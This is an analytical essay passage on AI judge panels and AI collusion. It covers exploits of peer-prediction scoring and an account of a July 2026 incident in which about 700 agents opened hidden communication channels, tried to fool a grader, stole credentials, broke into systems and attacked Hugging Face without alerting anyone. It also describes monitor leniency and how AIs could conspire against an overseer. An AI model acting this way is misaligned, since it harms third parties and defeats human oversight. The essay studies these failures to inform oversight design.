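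Kohli's panel shows the same pattern. Its three most correlated pairs all consisted of models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each company left seven judges that counted as 1.9 independent judges, fewer than the full panel's 2.2. Real differences between judges would still help. If the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.20, the full panel of nine would count as 3.5 independent judges.

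These measurements all require questions with known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that doesn't. The overseer asks about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. In an example with 100 such pairs, both models accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of those they both accept the true one too. The check detects these six shared errors but misses the other four, because a model that accepts only the false claim gives one yes and one no, just as a correct model does.

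The check therefore gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors, and the true number can be far higher. A strategic judge would avoid contradicting itself, so the check would miss all its lies.

### Scoring judges against one another

Peer prediction is meant to reward honest judges when the right answers are unknown. The simplest version pays two judges whenever they agree, but they can then earn the maximum by always saying "safe". To prevent this, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013 to reward judges for agreeing on the same question and penalize them when their answers to different questions agree.

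Suppose two judges review pieces of code, half of which contain sabotage. Each judge is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the other. Half of the pieces are longer than 100 lines, and length is unrelated to sabotage. The score is the first percentage in the table minus the second.

| What both judges report | Agree on the same code | Agree across different code | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
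| Their honest verdict | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Always "safe" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| The opposite of their verdict | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| "Sabotaged" if the code is over 100 lines | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Every row in the table is an equilibrium, meaning that neither judge can get a higher reward by changing strategy alone. Under the remedy, judges get no reward for always giving the same answer, but they get the same reward for reversing every verdict as for answering honestly, and six times as much for reporting the code's length.

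Two AI judges could produce the result in the last row without intending to deceive, if training had taught both to associate long code with sabotage. Two copies of one model that always give the same verdict would also score 0.50 if they called half of the code sabotaged, however often they were wrong. Peer prediction thus rewards the correlation that makes a panel unreliable. The overseer can discourage this by checking some answers itself, but it must then be able to find the truth, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

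Under the "surprisingly popular" rule, a related method, judges also predict how the others will vote. The winner is the answer that gets more votes than they predicted on average. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains that a share of votes means little unless one knows what the share would have been if a different answer were true.

The standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80 percent of people wrongly say yes and expect 95 percent to agree with them. The other 20 percent know that the capital is Harrisburg, but expect 80 percent of people to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 92 percent but the actual share is only 80, so the rule correctly selects "no".

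This rule works if a minority has the right answer and predicts that the majority will get it wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found little sign of such a minority among language models. On 35 expert-level questions, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80 percent of the time, and on the other question sets it did about as well as guessing. The models were much better at predicting other models' answers than at answering correctly.

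The rule also depends on honest predictions, and a small minority can exploit this. Suppose seven of nine judges correctly report that some code contains sabotage, and each expects 25 percent of the panel to say that it doesn't. Two hostile judges vote "no sabotage" and predict that nobody will vote that way. The average prediction for "no sabotage" is then 19 percent, but its actual share is 22 percent, so the rule selects "no sabotage". A majority vote would have correctly identified the sabotage, seven to two.

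## Collusion among AI participants and the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

AI judges can make the same mistake by accident, but AI systems can also act together on purpose. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them, or 58 percent, joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI said the figure of 700 was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

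### How the agents came to act together

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that all the agents installed software from the same internal server. They could create folders on it, so they left messages in the folder names. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting, and by July 13 the group had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

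Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents developed a universal cheat within four hours by working out how the test generates its flags. But they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail them if they had obtained a flag the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive this supposed grader, which led them to attack Hugging Face.

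METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not check the results in detail.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
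| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Helping others was the least common of these motives, but some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the group. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run early so that others could learn how the grading worked. It believed it had already spoiled its chances by seeing the flag, so the sacrifice may have seemed small.

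### One refusal and no reports

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found a few that held back:

- One agent called the activity malicious and took no part.
- Another had a key that could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to use the key for that, but kept investigating with stolen credentials.
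- A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. The agent that cast the veto had itself found the credentials that other agents used to enter Hugging Face.

Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. Debate and dispute games can work with a single honest participant, but only if it speaks up, so the agent that quietly refused would not have helped an overseer.

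The 58 percent figure probably understates how readily the agents joined, since some of the 1,200 may have stopped running before the attack began. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time that had been there for at least four hours, over 90 percent joined. If the members of a panel behaved like this, fewer than one in ten would remain honest, too few to win a majority vote.

The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI had launched. Most of the others never found the message board, so nobody knows whether they would have refused to join the attack. An overseer who tests copies of a model one at a time could find nearly all of them honest and still lose the honest majority once the copies can talk to one another.

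However, the agents were not serving as overseers. Nobody had asked them to check one another, they gained nothing by reporting, and they were all trying to get past the same grader. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. About 95 percent were instances of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. Reviewers with different training and opposing rewards might behave differently.

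### Can an overseer prevent collusion?

Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that collusion among many diverse AI systems would be fragile. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay adapted from that report, lists six conditions that help collusion and six that disrupt it. The last column of the table compares these conditions with the July attack.

| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | July 2026 |
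|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | About 700 attackers |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector can ruin the plan | The attack didn't need everyone |
| Similar participants | Different histories and opposing goals | About 95 percent were one model |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels | A shared message board |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions, hard to observe | Days of posts that all could read |
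| Everyone knows these circumstances | Participants lack this knowledge | Agents described their tasks and plans on the board |

In July, the number of participants was the only factor that should have made collusion harder. Drexler claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, so the attack doesn't refute him. But it suggests that large numbers give little protection when the participants are alike and can communicate.

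Drexler's argument has three main premises. Developers must be able to control what information each system receives, in training and in use. They must also be able to give the systems different knowledge and roles, so that some propose answers and others look for faults. Finally, a single critic that refuses to collude must be enough to expose a deception.

Critics reply that very capable systems could coordinate without exchanging messages. Each could predict the others' reasoning, then cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. People couldn't take part, because they can't predict the AIs' reasoning well enough.

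On this view, AIs don't need similar goals to collude. Suppose two AIs could disable their overseer and then toss a coin for control. Each values having control at 1 and every other outcome, including being shut down, at 0. The coin toss is worth 0.5 to each of them, so both prefer it to exposing the plan and being shut down. If their goals were exact opposites, each would value the other's control at −1, and the toss would be worth 0, no better than being shut down. Training two AIs to have exactly opposite goals may be far harder than giving them different ones.

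One reply to the critics is that an AI with no memory of earlier questions may not be able to tell a test from a decision that matters, so it risks exposure whenever it deceives. The main disagreement is over how well systems with different training could predict one another. Copies of one model have a clear advantage, because each can predict another from what it would do in the same position. Some people who find Drexler's argument convincing for large groups still expect two unconstrained debaters to collude once they become capable enough.

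Prover-estimator debate needs closely matched debaters, such as two copies of one model, but copies are also the participants most likely to collude.

### Trading programs that learn to collude

Simple programs can learn to collude without communicating or predicting one another's reasoning. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) analyses a market with two such programs. One chooses how many shares to buy or sell, and the other, the market maker, sets how strongly each trade moves the price. Each gradually adjusts its strategy to increase its own wealth, which includes its shares valued at the current price.

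Suppose the market maker holds 60 shares, the other program holds 40, and the price is $10. The other program buys one share, which raises the price to $10.50, and pays the new price. On paper, its wealth rises by $20 and the market maker's by $30, although the shares are no more valuable than before.

Foscari and colleagues define collusion as prices that stay above the level economic fundamentals justify. They prove that programs using a broad class of simple learning methods reach such prices in finite time and keep them there, even if the programs look only one step ahead. If the two programs hold no shares, one's gain is the other's loss and collusion can't last. They cite simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high by rewarding and punishing one another.

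An overseer could create the same incentive by accident. If it rewards two AI reviewers for each review they finish, both benefit when neither raises objections that slow the work. Training could reinforce this behavior even if neither reviewer planned to deceive anyone.

### A model that checks its peers

METR's investigation also provides some evidence on how well a language model checks similar models. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using credits worth about $400,000 over six days. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model.

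GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, and the model's account did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. METR then had another instance of the model review the case. The second instance suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because the agent had approval from the message board.

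METR saw no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed one. The model's leniency may have come from poor judgement rather than loyalty to its peers. Having an unrelated model read the same transcripts would help tell these explanations apart.

The agents in the attack also developed ways to check one another, including vetoes like the one that stopped the email. But another agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did, just as a result on a rollup stands if no one challenges it in time.

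### Rewards that discourage collusion

Several debate protocols already use zero-sum rewards, so that whatever one AI gains, the other loses. Foscari and colleagues' result supports this approach, since collusion in their market disappears when the game is purely competitive. But a zero-sum reward only makes the AIs' scores exact opposites. If both also want to avoid being retrained, for instance, they still have a reason to protect each other. The agents that gave up their own scores in July show that a model may not always put its score first, though their scores did not depend on beating other agents.

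An overseer could also pay AIs to expose one another. In the coin-toss example, staying silent is worth 0.5 to each AI. Suppose the overseer offers a payment worth 0.6 for reporting the plan, to be split if both report. An AI that treats the other's choice as fixed does better by reporting:

- If the other stays silent, reporting is worth 0.6 and silence 0.5.
- If the other reports, reporting is worth 0.3 and silence nothing.

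Two copies that expect to make the same choice would instead compare 0.5 each for silence with 0.3 each for reporting, and stay silent. Paying every informant the full 0.6 removes this problem, but the total cost rises with the number of copies, reaching 420 for 700 copies. Competition authorities often let only the first cartel member to confess go unpunished, a rule that suits rival companies better than copies of one model.

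"AI Safety Without Trusting AI" argues for making collusion vulnerable to a single defector, but it reports no experiments. Paying an AI to inform also requires something the AI values, and a colluding partner might offer more for silence, as in the bribery attack on votes. Paying every informant in full could encourage AIs to invent plots, so the overseer would have to verify each report. A simpler first step would be to give every agent a way to reach a person, which some of the July agents thought they lacked.

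### Separate developers and limited communication

Choosing AIs from different developers may make it harder for them to predict one another, but it doesn't guarantee that they behave differently. The July attack involved two OpenAI models, but METR notes reports that other companies' agents have improvised similar message boards. Models from different companies also make many of the same errors.

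Separately trained systems can converge on the same behaviour. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that AI traders with different starting strategies and settings come to trade alike because they all learn from the same prices. The traders aren't colluding, since each is too small to affect the price and ignores its effect on the others. But an overseer who trains several AIs on feedback from the same judge might likewise find that they all learn similar strategies.

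Limiting communication proved difficult. OpenAI had closed one channel on July 6 by replacing the software server, which erased the messages earlier agents had left there. The first agents in METR's data started on the evening of July 7, and within about 20 hours some were communicating again. The agent that founded the main message board a few hours later didn't know about the other board. Agents also passed messages by editing the descriptions of stored files and by requesting web pages with made-up names.

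Giving each agent its own copy of the server would have closed these channels. Any service that one agent can change and another can read may carry messages, so an overseer has to check every shared service.

Agents that think alike may also need very little communication to coordinate. METR observed that these agents often understood messages even when essential context seemed to be missing, perhaps because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This gives some support to the critics' claim that similar systems can coordinate easily, though these agents did exchange messages.

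Drexler also recommends using fixed models that treat each question as a separate decision. Unlike the trading programs, such models can't learn to collude while they are in use, but they could follow a collusive strategy learned in training.

### How compute becomes votes and earnings become compute

A participant with enough compute can produce votes cheaply by copying its model. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, after which each copy costs $10 to review a decision and vote. Against 100 honest votes, 50 copies hold a third of the total and 101 hold a majority. Running those 101 copies costs $1,010, however much the honest participants spent on training their own models.

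The overseer can avoid this by giving one vote to each separately trained model instead of one to each copy. A second vote could then cost another $100 million if the overseer can recognise copies, but a dishonest developer might retrain a copy slightly and present it as a new model.

Cryptographic signatures don't solve this problem. On July 13, agents on the message board began signing their messages after one had accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 agents published keys, and they signed 429 messages. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key wrote a message, but one participant can hold any number of keys.

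If an AI can keep what it earns, it can buy compute to run more copies of itself. For example, a trading model that makes $50 a day after costs could pay for five extra votes a day at the price above. It could trade honestly for months, like the imitators in logical induction, and then spend its savings on votes in a panel that decides something more important. Honest participants would need to watch its wealth in the market as well as its votes in the panel.

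Dou and colleagues find that each AI trader's profit falls towards zero as more of them use the same strategy, so a thousand copies of a successful trader would not earn a thousand times as much. In their model, the most sophisticated human traders always outperform the AIs, partly because the AIs have no private information. An AI with access to confidential company data might not face that disadvantage. Copies that can no longer profit from trading could also look for other work.

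Individual budgets may not prevent a group from pooling its resources. Each agent in July had its own budget, but agents could pass work to one another. The agent that founded the main message board gave its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget. While active, this second agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. It also had other agents find participants that had little budget left and recruit them for experiments that could end their runs.

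The group obtained more computing resources, without earning or paying for them, by breaking into an environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. It used this environment as a base for the attack on Hugging Face.
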